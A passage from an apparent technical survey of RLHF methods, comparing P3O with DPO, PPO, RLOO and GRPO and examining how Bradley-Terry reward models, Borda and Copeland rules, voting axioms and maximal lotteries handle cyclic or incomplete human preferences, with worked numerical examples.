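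Wu et al. measured each policy's reward against its KL divergence from the reference policy. In summarisation, P3O-V2 reached almost the highest reward of any method and had the best trade-off between reward and divergence. At the same reward, DPO's divergence was 25% higher than P3O-V2's. On the Helpful and Harmless data, P3O-V1 had a better trade-off than PPO, and P3O-V2 a better one than DPO, at both model sizes. P3O's advantage in reward was between 0.1 and 0.3.

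These rewards come from the same model that guided the training, so Wu and colleagues also asked GPT-4 which of two responses was more helpful. For each method they used the version of the policy that had reached the highest reward, and they took P3O-V2 as their P3O. The policies differed in more than reward:

| | P3O | DPO (online) | PPO | Supervised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | −0.302 | −0.298 | −0.613 | −1.195 |
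| KL divergence per response | 9.83 | 12.01 | 7.02 | 0 |
| Average length in tokens | 80 | 89 | 109 | 113 |

GPT-4 preferred P3O's responses to PPO's 57.0% of the time, and to the supervised model's 69.3% of the time. DPO and P3O were almost level on reward, with DPO's response scoring higher in 49.5% of comparisons, but GPT-4 preferred DPO's response in only 45.4%. Wu and colleagues suggest that DPO's greater divergence may have made its responses worse in ways the reward model didn't detect. They suggest that DPO diverges more because its gradient, which has the same direction as P3O's but a different weight, moves the policy towards a target policy without directly using the reward. Its intermediate steps therefore may not give the best reward for a given divergence.

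P3O had moved further from the reference policy than PPO had, so some of its lead over PPO may come from having optimised the reward further. Length probably doesn't explain the lead, because language models acting as judges tend to favour longer answers and P3O's were the shortest.

If the comparisons used 280 prompts, as the reward curves for this dataset did, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. P3O's lead over PPO would then probably be real, but its lead over DPO could easily be due to chance. The results date from 2023 and cover models of at most six billion parameters. GPT-4, rather than human judges, compared the responses, and it assessed only helpfulness, although the dataset also covers harmlessness.

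Wu and colleagues also tested the clipping and the KL penalty separately. Clipping improved the trade-off between reward and divergence early in training but slightly lowered the final reward, and it helped more at higher learning rates. They tried four strengths for the KL penalty, and the larger ones improved the trade-off slightly but lowered the final reward by more.

### Leave-one-out and group averages

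P3O's central update was not entirely new. In 2019, Kool, van Hoof and Welling had published an estimator now known as REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), after REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, applied it to training language models on human preferences. For each prompt, the policy generates $k$ responses, and each response's baseline is the average reward of the others:

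$$\frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \Big( r(y_i) - \frac{1}{k-1} \sum_{j \neq i} r(y_j) \Big)\, \nabla \log \pi(y_i).$$

With two responses, the only other reward is the partner's, and the expression becomes

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \Big[ \big( r(y_1) - r(y_2) \big) \nabla \log \pi(y_1) + \big( r(y_2) - r(y_1) \big) \nabla \log \pi(y_2) \Big].$$

Collecting the terms gives the pairwise policy gradient for that pair. When both samples are drawn from the current policy, the importance weights equal 1, so P3O without clipping is RLOO with $k = 2$.

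With more than two responses, the RLOO gradient equals the average of the pairwise gradient over all possible pairs. RLOO is therefore one way to extend P3O beyond two responses, which Wu and colleagues left for future work. If four responses have rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, RLOO gives the first an advantage of 1 and each of the others −1/3.

GRPO's group average includes the response itself, so before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, its advantages are RLOO's multiplied by $(k-1)/k$. Adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt also leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged, because the average shifts by that constant and the standard deviation stays the same. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) accordingly describes both baselines as local to the prompt.

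GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which removes the scale of the reward differences, while P3O keeps it. With two responses, GRPO's advantages are 1 and −1 whether the rewards are 2 and 1 or 2 and 1.9. P3O's update is ten times as large in the first case.

Lambert points out that developers could combine RLOO's advantage with PPO's clipping, and P3O is close to the two-sample version of that combination. The clipping may add little, since in Ahmadian and colleagues' PPO runs it affected the loss less than 5% of the time on average, and removing it made no meaningful difference to learning. This fits Wu and colleagues' finding that clipping matters less at low learning rates, although P3O's clipping limits on whole responses would take effect more often than PPO's limits on tokens.

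### Later comparisons and adoption

Ahmadian and colleagues tested RLOO with Pythia and Llama models on the same two datasets as P3O. RLOO had higher win rates than PPO, DPO and RAFT, a method that fine-tunes the policy on the best of several samples. They did not test P3O, but its unclipped update is a case of RLOO, so their results indirectly support P3O's approach.

Xu, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF*, object that methods like P3O and DPO treat a whole response as one action. They say this makes the reward sparse, so it is hard to work out which tokens earned it and learning takes more samples. Wu and colleagues had argued that annotators compare whole responses, so the data contain no token-level judgements. Ahmadian and colleagues found that treating the response as one action did not reduce performance. In their PPO runs, the reward was highest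 with $\lambda = 1$, the setting that relies least on the value function's later predictions. They attribute this to pretraining, which leaves only a few likely tokens at each step. Their evidence comes from summaries and short dialogues. However, DeepSeek trained models to produce long chains of reasoning using GRPO, which also gives every token in a response the same advantage.

Xu and colleagues at ByteDance developed a different pairwise form of PPO. A model estimates the probability that each response is better than a fixed reference answer, and this probability is the reward. A shift in a scalar reward would cancel in this comparison too. They kept a value function but had trouble training it. It could not predict the win probability accurately without the reference answer as input, but including that answer gave it information that the policy lacked when generating the response. They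 report better results than standard PPO but did not compare their method with P3O.

Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, compared DPO with GRPO on a Bradley-Terry reward, starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They used AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge model compares responses with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The length-corrected win rate was 40.3% for DPO, 41.9% for GRPO with a large reward model, and 39.9% for GRPO with a small one. GRPO trains online and uses a baseline that cancels the shift in reward, but it had no clear advantage over DPO in this test. The comparison again did not include P3O.

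Wu and colleagues presented P3O in a talk at a NeurIPS workshop in 2023, but there is little sign that developers adopted it. According to Interconnects' *Do we need RL for RLHF?*, the developers of Starling, a seven-billion-parameter model, settled on Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment, an earlier method by P3O's second author, Banghua Zhu. In April 2026, the paper's Hugging Face page listed no models that cited it, though this is weak evidence because many developers don't link their models to papers. The outline of RLHF Book's *Lecture 3*, which covers the main policy-gradient algorithms for language models, includes RLOO, PPO, GRPO and two newer variants, but not P3O.

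Comparing responses to the same prompt has nevertheless become common. Umer and colleagues call GRPO the standard algorithm for online training, and *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (2025) uses RLOO to train models that reason before answering. Neither algorithm derives from P3O. RLOO is older, and DeepSeek introduced GRPO mainly to save the computing resources a value function requires.

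## Preferences that no single score can represent

P3O, RLOO and GRPO ignore the overall level of the reward scores, but with a learned reward model they still depend on scores. A more basic criticism is that for some preferences no set of scores is correct. The argument has three premises:

- A single score puts all the responses to a prompt in a complete and transitive order. Complete means that of any two responses, one ranks higher or they tie. Transitive means that if A ranks above B and B above C, then A ranks above C.
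- People's preferences sometimes lack such an order, either within one person or in a group whose judgements developers pool.
- When the order is missing, the mismatch changes what training produces.

The premise about order follows from how numbers work. The other two depend on evidence and on the training method.

### From an order to exact probabilities

Bradley-Terry scores imply more than a ranking. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa, 2026) sets out three transitivity conditions of increasing strength. Suppose raters choose A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time. Weak stochastic transitivity requires them to choose A over C at least 50% of the time, moderate stochastic transitivity at least 70%, and strong stochastic transitivity at least 80%.

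The Bradley-Terry model implies the strong condition and also determines the exact probability of choosing A over C from the other two comparisons. The odds multiply, so the odds of A over C must be 7/3 × 4, or about 9.3 to 1, a probability of about 90%. If raters choose A over C 80% of the time, no scores fit all three comparisons, even though the order A, B, C agrees with every majority.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives a simple test, which is to convert the probabilities of preferring A over B, B over C and C over A into log-odds and add them up. Under the Bradley-Terry model, each log-odds is a difference between two scores, so the sum is zero. In the case above, the sum is 0.85.

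A reward model can misestimate the percentage of people who prefer one response to another and still rank every pair as the majority does. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove that scores can match the majority on every pair if and only if the preferences contain no Condorcet cycle, a loop of responses in which a majority prefers each one to the next.

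### A cycle among three groups of raters

Suppose 40% of raters rank three responses A, B, C, another 35% rank them B, C, A, and the remaining 25% rank them C, A, B. Each rater's ranking is transitive, but the group prefers A to B by 65 to 35, B to C by 75 to 25, and C to A by 60 to 40.

A Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of the three comparisons gives A a score of about 0.07, B 0.13 and C −0.20. Its predictions differ from the raters' choices on every pair:

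| Comparison | Raters | Fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 65% | 48% |
| B over C | 75% | 58% |
| C over A | 60% | 43% |

Each prediction is about 17 percentage points too low. The model fits only the non-cyclic part of the data, which puts B slightly ahead of A.

Training then magnifies this small lead. If the reference policy produces the three responses equally often and $\beta$ is 1, the best policy produces A 35% of the time, B 38% and C 27%. With $\beta = 0.1$ the figures are 33%, 65% and 2%. With $\beta = 0.01$ it produces B almost every time, although 65% of raters would rather have A. In a small experiment by Swamy and colleagues with three groups whose pooled preferences were cyclic, the policy trained on a reward model also typically settled on a single option.

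There is some case for choosing B, which only 25% of raters rank last, compared with 35% for A and 40% for C. But whichever single response the policy always gave, a majority of raters would prefer one of the other two, so the minimax winner here is a mixture of all three.

### Why the fit follows the Borda order

An option's Borda score is its average win rate against the other options. A wins 65% against B and 40% against C, so its Borda score is 0.525. B's is 0.55 and C's is 0.425, which puts the options in the same order as the fitted scores. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the two orders agree under certain conditions.

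The reason is visible in the loss. Setting its derivative with respect to the score $r_i$ of response $y_i$ to zero gives

$$\sum_{j \neq i} \sigma(r_i - r_j) = \sum_{j \neq i} P(y_i \succ y_j).$$

When the model fits the data best, each response's predicted win rates add up to the same total as its actual win rates. In the table, the model predicts that B wins 52% against A and 58% against C, an average of 55%, which is B's Borda score. A response that the model scores higher also has a higher predicted win rate against every opponent, so ranking responses by the model's scores is the same as ranking them by average win rate.

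The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn evenly from all responses, and a model free to give each response any score. Siththaranjan and colleagues also add a small penalty on large scores, because a response that won every comparison would otherwise get an infinite score.

The fitted scores in this example depend on how often annotators compare each pair. If they compare A with B twice as often as the other pairs, the scores become about 0.2 for A, 0 for B and −0.2 for C, so A ranks first even though no rater's preferences have changed. In practice, the pairs come from responses the language model generated, so common kinds of response carry more weight.

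Siththaranjan and colleagues prove the result for any "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as who is judging. In their hypothetical example, a company trains a college-admissions assistant on its users' choices. Most users have high incomes and prefer other content to information about a grant for low-income students. The comparisons record how many users prefer each response, but not how much the choice matters to them, so the assistant learns to mention the grant less.

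IPO, which maximises an average win rate directly, also favours B if the competing responses come evenly from A, B and C.

### Majorities and Copeland winners

Borda scores can put one option first when a majority prefers another, even when there is no cycle. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), two people in a group of five rank the colours red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green. Blue beats both red and green by three to two, so it is the Condorcet winner, the option that a majority prefers to each alternative. But when each person's pairwise preferences are counted separately, red wins seven comparisons and blue wins six, so Borda puts red first. The paper calls this counterintuitive. A defender of Borda could answer that nobody ranks red last, while two of the five rank blue last.

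Swamy and colleagues say that training a reward model is "akin to computing Copeland Winners". A Copeland winner is the option that beats the most other options by majority. In the three-group example, each response beats exactly one other, so all three tie under Copeland, but the Bradley-Terry fit ranks B first.

The difference comes from how they write down the preferences. Their formula adds up an option's preferences over all the others, each on a scale from −1 to 1. Their illustration contains only unanimous choices and even splits, so each entry is 1, −1 or 0 and the total is wins minus losses. With the three groups' graded preferences, the totals are 0.1 for A, 0.2 for B and −0.3 for C, which again gives the Borda order.

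Copeland is the better description when each pair has only one label, because a single label, like a Copeland comparison, is either a win or a loss. This helps explain a result that Dong and colleagues attribute to Xiao and colleagues (2025), that RLHF respects majorities and picks the Condorcet winner if a single person judges each comparison. The majority on each pair is then whatever that person chose. If the labels contain no cycle, the top response has won all its comparisons, the next has lost only one, and so on, so the order by wins matches every label.

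On that reading, the result applies to the recorded labels, not to the wider population's preferences. Suppose a different rater, picked at random from the three groups, judges each pair. About 33% of the time, the three labels form a cycle and the scores tie. A comes first 26% of the time, B 26% and C 15%. The outcome depends mostly on who judged which pair. A real reward model also learns from similar responses to other prompts, which averages over many such labels and probably moves its ranking back towards the Borda ranking.

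### Evidence from individuals

Amos Tversky's 1969 experiment is the best-known evidence that one person's preferences can run in a cycle. He asked people to choose between pairs of gambles from a set that ranged, in small steps, from a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of winning $4.00. Some participants usually chose the larger prize when the gambles were neighbours in the range and the odds looked nearly the same, but chose the better odds when the gambles were at opposite ends. Tversky had selected these participants because they showed signs of the pattern in a preliminary session, so the experiment shows that such cycles can occur but not how common they are.

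In 2011, Michel Regenwetter and colleagues reconsidered Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies. They argued that the usual test cannot distinguish cyclic preferences from changing ones. A person's ranking may be transitive at every moment but change between occasions. A single rater who held the ranking A > B > C on 40% of occasions, B > C > A on 35%, and C > A > B on 25% would produce the same percentages as the three groups above.

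Regenwetter and colleagues therefore used a stricter test. Any ranking of three options agrees with at most two of the three preferences in a cycle. So if someone always chooses according to some ranking, even one that changes between choices, the probabilities of choosing A over B, B over C and C over A add up to at most 2. In the three-group example they add up to exactly 2. If A always beats B, B always beats C and C always beats A, they add up to 3, which changing rankings cannot explain. Regenwetter and colleagues concluded that data from many of the studies designed to produce cyclic choices were consistent with transitive preferences.

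Swamy and colleagues cite Tversky when they write that transitivity contradicts findings in psychology, but the matter is less settled than they suggest. The dispute matters less for reward learning than for psychology, because the reward model is trained only on how often people choose one response over another. If those percentages form a cycle, no scores fit them, whatever caused the cycle.

### Evidence from groups

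The case for cycles is stronger for groups, because pooling transitive individual rankings can create one. In a 1954 study, Kenneth May asked 62 students to choose between three hypothetical marriage partners who differed in intelligence, looks and wealth. The students preferred the first partner to the second by 39 to 23, the second to the third by 57 to 5, and the third to the first by 33 to 29. Swamy and colleagues cite the study to show that pooled preferences can be cyclic even if each person's are not. In May's data, however, 17 of the students also made cyclic choices themselves, and the three majority shares add up to 2.08, slightly more than the maximum of 2 that transitive individuals could produce.

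Liu and colleagues prove a much stronger result. With three or more annotators, the probability of at least one Condorcet cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. Dong and colleagues mistakenly describe this as growth in the number of annotators.

If three annotators each rank three responses at random, the majority preferences form a cycle (A over B, B over C, and C over A, or the reverse) with probability 1/18. Ten responses ranked this way include 120 sets of three, so they contain nearly seven such cycles on average.

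The theorem also covers annotators who tend to prefer some responses to others. Liu and colleagues give each response a positive weight, and each annotator builds a ranking from the top by repeatedly picking one of the remaining responses, with probability proportional to its weight. The chance of ranking one response above another is then its weight divided by the sum of the two weights. This is the Bradley-Terry formula, so a reward model can fit the preferences of the whole annotator population perfectly. The cycles arise because a small panel is a noisy sample of that population. If the weights differ and the number of responses stays fixed, adding annotators makes the cycles disappear. The theorem therefore shows that no scores can match every majority of a small panel on a large set of responses, but it doesn't show that the public's preferences are cyclic.

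Researchers have not well established how often cycles occur in the data used to train real reward models, whether the labels come from human annotators or language models. Detecting a cycle among three responses to a prompt requires all three pairwise comparisons, but each annotator sees only a small subset of the responses, as Dai and Fleisig (2024) note in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*. A raw count of cycles would also be misleading because noise alone can produce them. If three responses are equally good and each label is effectively a coin toss, the labels form a cycle a quarter of the time. Okahara and colleagues, citing Regenwetter and others, add that the number of cyclic triples need not rise steadily as preferences move further from a transitive order.

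### What a reward model can tell apart

A reward model computes each score from an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the response, so two responses with the same embedding must get the same score. Dong and colleagues prove that the reward model's excess loss, meaning its loss above the lowest possible for the given preferences, splits into two parts. The embedding loss comes from treating different responses as the same. The agreement cost comes from preferences that no scores can fit, even though the responses have different embeddings.

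In the example, raters prefer the first response to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first, each by two to one. This is the strongest evenly balanced cycle possible when each rater's own preferences are transitive. If the embedding cannot distinguish the first response from the third, the model has to predict an even split between them, although raters prefer the third by two to one. If the embedding distinguishes all three, the scores still cannot fit the preferences, because the log-odds around the cycle add up to about 2.08, and any set of scores would make them add up to zero.

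They measured both parts on ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and human comparisons of chatbot replies, using existing sentence encoders to produce the embeddings. As the embeddings became more detailed, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose. This suggests that real preferences contain structure that scores can't capture. It does not show how often preferences form cycles, because preferences can depart from Bradley-Terry without being cyclic.

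Dong and colleagues also report that the total loss was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail, and they conclude that a richer embedding can make a reward model worse. Cycles alone cannot cause this. If a richer embedding preserves every distinction that a coarser one makes, the reward model can still assign the same scores, so its best possible loss cannot rise. The increase in the experiments probably comes from imperfect fitting. The separate finding that some loss remains even with the best embedding does not depend on this increase, and it also applies to DPO.

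### Voting axioms

Social choice theory studies how to combine many people's rankings into one. It judges voting rules by axioms, which are conditions that a reasonable rule should meet. Arrow's theorem shows that with three or more options, no rule that accepts every possible set of rankings can meet all three of the following axioms. Unanimity requires that if everyone prefers A to B, the collective ranking places A above B. Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires that the collective order of A and B depend only on how people rank those two. Non-dictatorship requires that no single person dictate the collective ranking.

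*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies this theorem to RLHF. It also applies Amartya Sen's theorem that a rule that accepts all rankings and respects unanimity can protect the individual rights of at most one person. Both theorems show that no rule can meet all of their conditions for every possible set of rankings, but a particular dataset may still contain no conflict.

In the three-group example, the Bradley-Terry fit violates independence. It ranks B above A when the data include all three responses. If developers remove C, only the 65 to 35 comparison between A and B is left, and the fit ranks A above B.

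Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda result gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. Suppose a quarter of the group that ranks the responses A, B, C (10% of all raters) falsely claims to prefer C to B. B's Borda score drops from 0.55 to 0.50, C's rises to 0.475, and A, the group's real favourite, wins with 0.525. If the whole group lies, C, its least favourite, wins with 0.625. An annotator who sees only a few of the pairs would find it hard to judge how much to misreport.

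Borda satisfies unanimity, also known as Pareto optimality. If everyone has a transitive ranking and prefers A to B, A scores higher because it does at least as well as B against every other response and wins their direct comparison. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that this guarantee can fail when the reward model can't score each response separately because its reward must be a weighted sum of fixed features. The result holds for a wide class of loss functions, including the Bradley-Terry loss. Fitting such a reward can also violate pairwise majority consistency, which requires the reward to follow the majority on every pair whenever a reward of this form can.

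In their example, each response has two features. One group of voters wants the sum of the features to be high, and a smaller group wants the first feature to be low. The groups disagree about every pair among the three main responses, and the reward that best fits the larger group's majority on these pairs depends almost entirely on the first feature. A near-copy of one response has a slightly lower first feature and a second feature raised by a little more than that. Both groups prefer the copy, but the reward ranks it below the original.

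Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain why the loss permits this. Disagreement between voters keeps the weights small, which limits how much the fit can capture. Comparisons between very different responses affect the loss more than comparisons between near-copies, so the fit mostly reflects them. Hollender and Kraiczy apply this to written principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness, treating each principle as a voter. A response could then be both less helpful and more toxic than another and still get a higher reward.

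More flexible reward models do not remove the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can still fail when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width and suitable limits on its parameters. The polynomial construction needs eight responses for degree 2 and more as the degree rises. These worst-case results show that failure is possible, but not that it is common in practice.

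One remedy, from Ge and colleagues, is a new rule called leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality. It satisfies both axioms for weighted-sum rewards but, unlike reward training, does not minimise a loss. Hollender and Kraiczy keep the loss and change the data. If the comparisons, as vectors in the feature space, are equally long and spread evenly over all directions, a weighted-sum reward respects unanimity under suitable assumptions, even for responses outside the dataset, though it can still go against majorities. Real comparisons are not spread this evenly, so for now the result is a reason to choose comparison data more carefully.

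Dai and Fleisig question how directly the axioms apply to reward models. In an election, voters choose among a fixed list of candidates. A reward model has to score responses that no annotator has seen, and the annotators are only a sample of the population it's meant to represent. It also doesn't need to pick a single winner. Dai and Fleisig therefore restate unanimity and consistency as conditions on scores for unseen responses, and argue that which axioms matter depends on the decision being made.

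### Incomplete preferences

All of this assumes that people can compare any two responses. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that people sometimes can't, because the responses are good in different ways that can't be measured on a common scale. Their example is a person deciding whether to stay in a democratic country and face a severe risk of poverty, or move to a country with material security but no political freedom. The person may prefer neither option, yet not consider them equally good. They call this a preferential gap, and cite experiments by Cettolin and Riedl (2019) and by Nielsen and Rigotti (2023) as evidence that such gaps exist.

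A small improvement to one response breaks a tie but can leave a gap in place. Suppose someone asks a model for advice on this choice, and response A recommends staying while response B recommends leaving. If the person were exactly indifferent between them, a slightly clearer version of A would be better than B. If there is a gap, the clearer version is better than A, but the person still can't rank it against B. Scores cannot represent this, because if A and B have equal scores and the clearer version scores higher than A, it must also score higher than B.

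A preference model does somewhat better because it can give each pair its own probability. If people forced to choose between incomparable responses pick each equally often, the model can predict 100% for the clearer version of A over A, and 50% for either version against B. The Bradley-Terry model cannot, because those probabilities violate strong stochastic transitivity. But a prediction of 50% could mean that everyone is indifferent, that half the raters strongly prefer each response, or that every rater finds the two impossible to compare. A developer might want the language model to pick either response in the first case, adapt to the user in the second, and present both options and let the user choose in the third. When annotators must choose one response, their choices don't show which case applies.

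Tan and colleagues suggest representations that leave such pairs unranked, including rewards with several separate components and utilities that are ranges instead of single numbers. They concede that a score is compact and applies to new situations, whereas a long list of comparisons gives little guidance about choices that aren't on it.

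## The minimax winner and the self-play method of Swamy et al. (2024)

In the three-group example, a majority prefers some other response to each response, so the minimax winner is a mixture of responses. No single response or other mixture beats it more than half the time. SPO, the method of Swamy et al. (2024), trains a policy towards such a mixture.

### Preferences as a zero-sum game

SPO puts preferences on a scale from −1 to 1. If $P(y \succ y')$ is the probability that a rater prefers $y$ to $y'$, the preference function is

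$$M(y, y') = 2P(y \succ y') - 1.$$

A value of 1 means that every rater prefers $y$, −1 that every rater prefers $y'$, and 0 that they split evenly. The function is antisymmetric: swapping the two responses changes only the sign, so $M(y', y) = -M(y, y')$, and a response compared with itself gets 0. In the three-group example, the majorities of 65%, 75% and 60% become margins of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2:

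| | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| B | −0.3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0 |

These numbers can serve as the payoffs of a game. Two players each choose a probability distribution over the responses, and a referee draws one response from each. The first player receives the margin of the first response over the second, and the second player loses the same amount, which makes the game zero-sum. If the players choose $p$ and $q$, the first player's expected payoff is

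$$M(p, q) = \sum_{y, y'} p(y)\, q(y')\, M(y, y').$$

The minimax winner is the distribution with the best worst case:

$$p^* \in \arg\max_{p} \min_{q} M(p, q).$$

Von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that the highest payoff the first player can guarantee equals the lowest payoff the second player can limit them to. Antisymmetry puts the players in identical positions, so this common value is zero. There is therefore always a distribution that wins at least half the time against every opponent, even when preferences are cyclic. If one response beats each of the others by majority, the minimax winner always chooses it. When preferences follow from scores, that response is the one with the highest score.

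To solve the example, let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be the probabilities of A, B and C. The mixture must have a margin of at least zero against each response:

$$0.2c - 0.3b \geq 0, \qquad 0.3a - 0.5c \geq 0, \qquad 0.5b - 0.2a \geq 0.$$

The first condition gives $c \geq 1.5b$, the third gives $b \geq 0.4a$, and the second gives $0.6a \geq c$. Together they give $c \geq 1.5b \geq 0.6a \geq c$, which is possible only if all three are equalities. The minimax winner is therefore unique, and it produces A 50% of the time, B 20% and C 30%. This mixture ties with every response. Against A, it loses 0.06 on average through B and gains 0.06 through C. Against B, it gains 0.15 through A and loses 0.15 through C. Against C, it loses 0.1 through A and gains 0.1 through B.

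Each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. B gets the smallest share, although it has the highest Borda score. If raters preferred B to C more strongly, A's share would rise instead of B's, because the mixture would need more A to keep B from beating it. Reward-based training from a uniform reference policy cannot reach this mixture, because it gives B the largest share whatever the KL penalty.

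### Origins and properties

The idea comes from voting theory, where it is called a maximal lottery. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015) traces it to Kreweras (1965) and to Fishburn (1984), who proposed it independently and studied it in more detail. Kreweras counted only which option wins each majority vote, ignoring the size of the majority. His version would give A, B and C a probability of one third each.

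Economists, mathematicians, political scientists and computer scientists later rediscovered the idea. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík et al., 2015) brought it into machine learning as the von Neumann winner. In a dueling-bandit problem, a learner repeatedly picks two options and observes only which one wins. For example, a search engine can blend two rankings of the same documents and see which one a user's behaviour favours. Most earlier work assumed that one option beats all the others. Dudík and colleagues dropped that assumption by letting the learner randomise among options.

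They also point out that identical copies of an option can change the Borda or Copeland winner. Suppose the three-group example contains B twice, and the copies tie with each other. A's average win rate rises to 0.57, because A now has two opponents that it beats, while B's falls to 0.53, so B loses first place to A. The minimax winner still produces A 50% of the time and C 30%, and the two copies of B share the other 20%. This stability is guaranteed only for exact copies. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, note that a near-copy can change the mixture however close it is to the original. This matters for language models because they can word the same answer in many ways.

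Brandl and colleagues prove that only one rule that meets some basic conditions satisfies two further requirements:

- If two groups of voters separately arrive at the same lottery, the combined group also arrives at it.
- Adding variants of one option does not change the probabilities of the others, and the variants divide their share as they would if they were the only options.

That rule is the maximal lottery. No deterministic rule satisfies both requirements. Swamy et al. consider the first requirement useful for developers who combine preference datasets.

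A more recent argument compares rules by the average utility they give annotators. Suppose each annotator has a utility for every response and chooses between two responses by the Bradley-Terry formula, with the utilities multiplied by a factor $s$, so that a larger $s$ makes choices more reliable. A rule's distortion is the highest achievable average utility divided by the average utility under the rule, in the worst case that fits the comparisons. Halpern and colleagues report a result by Gölz and colleagues that, for large $s$, the maximal lottery's distortion is at most about $s/2$. No rule can guarantee less when each annotator makes a single comparison. Reward-based training without a KL penalty has a worst-case distortion of at least about $s$. These are worst cases, so the difference may be smaller or absent on typical data.

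### Whether users want a randomised answer

In the three-group example, the minimax winner serves users worse than a policy that always gives B, measured by how many get their favourite and least favourite responses. Each user sees only one answer, so if each gets a separate draw from the minimax winner, 34.5% get their favourite and another 34.5% get their least favourite. If the policy always gives B, 35% get their favourite and only 25% get their least favourite.

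No competing policy would win more than half of the comparisons against the minimax winner, whereas always giving A would win 65% against always giving B. Over many prompts like this one, the minimax winner would also avoid giving any group its least favourite response every time. Always giving B would leave a quarter of the users with their least favourite every time. Swamy et al. similarly write that the minimax winner never makes a significant part of the population consistently unhappy.

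That claim is too strong. When there are only two responses and 51% of raters prefer the first, the minimax winner always gives the first, and the other 49% never get the response they want. When raters split exactly evenly, every mixture is a minimax winner, including one that always gives the same response. The minimax winner has to randomise only when preferences form a cycle. Yet Swamy and colleagues motivate their method with a population split into two equal halves. They object that a small error in a reward model can lead the policy to choose one option almost exclusively, but a small error in the estimated preferences would do the same to the minimax winner.

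Other researchers want disagreement to count for more. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes that each group's favourite response should have a probability of at least some positive fraction of the group's share of the population. The minimax winner fails this condition in the 51% case because it gives the minority's favourite a probability of zero. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, use lotteries to choose among language models instead of responses. They find that a maximal lottery can favour models that do very badly on particular tasks or for particular groups of users. They propose lotteries that optimise the worst case over plausible changes in the preference data.

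The minimax winner needs to randomise only when no response beats all the others, so a cycle among unpopular responses makes no difference. According to Brandl and colleagues, studies of political elections suggest that one option usually does beat all the others. However, in one simulation they cite, with 15 voters, the chance of this fell from 98% with three options to 59% with 50. A language model can give far more than 50 responses to a prompt, so randomisation might be common, although a few kinds of answer may account for most of the responses. Maximal lotteries also tend to include few options. For up to 30 options, the average number with a positive probability was below four.

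Brandl and colleagues think people are more likely to accept lotteries for frequent, low-stakes choices, such as where coworkers eat lunch or which song an internet radio station plays next. They expect strong objections to a lottery in a presidential election. Prompts to a language model include both low-stakes and high-stakes questions. Varying the answer to a request for a dinner idea does no harm, but two people who ask whether they can combine the same two medicines should not get opposite advice because of a random draw. Felsenthal and Machover, who studied maximal lotteries in 1992, regarded public acceptance as an empirical question and wanted to consult public opinion before anyone used the lotteries.

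*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* treats a mixture as the honest response to a cycle. If three people's colour preferences form a perfectly symmetrical cycle, the group has no collective favourite, but a reward model would still pick one because of accidents of training. A policy can also express disagreement without choosing an answer at random. Halpern and colleagues mention showing the user several answers side by side, writing a consensus statement, or choosing an answer to fit the user's stated preferences.

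### Why one player is enough

The usual way to find a minimax winner is to run two no-regret learning algorithms against each other. In every round, each algorithm chooses a distribution and then receives the loss that each choice would have incurred. Its regret after $T$ rounds, $\mathrm{Reg}(T)$, is its total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed choice in hindsight, and the algorithm is no-regret if $\mathrm{Reg}(T)/T$ approaches zero. Freund and Schapire showed in the 1990s that when both players of a zero-sum game use no-regret algorithms, their average strategies approach an equilibrium. Dudík and colleagues used this approach, known as sparring, for one of their algorithms.

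Training two large neural networks against each other requires keeping both in memory and is notoriously unstable. Swamy and colleagues prove that one player is enough. Suppose that in round $t$ the first player uses $p_t$ and the second uses $q_t$. If the first player chose $p$ instead, its loss would be $-M(p, q_t)$. If the second player chose $p$ instead, its loss would be $M(p_t, p)$, which equals $-M(p, p_t)$ by antisymmetry. When $p_t = q_t$, these two losses are equal for every $p$. Two copies of one algorithm that start with the same distribution and share any random numbers they use therefore receive the same losses, make the same update, and are still identical in the next round. The second copy is redundant, so developers can train a single policy against itself.

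The main theorem states that the average of the $T$ policies, $\bar p$, is a minimax winner up to an error of $2\,\mathrm{Reg}(T)/T$. With one player, the proof takes a few lines. A policy always ties with itself, so the learner's loss is zero in every round. Its regret is then the largest total margin that any fixed alternative $p$ would have had against the policies $p_1, \dots, p_T$:

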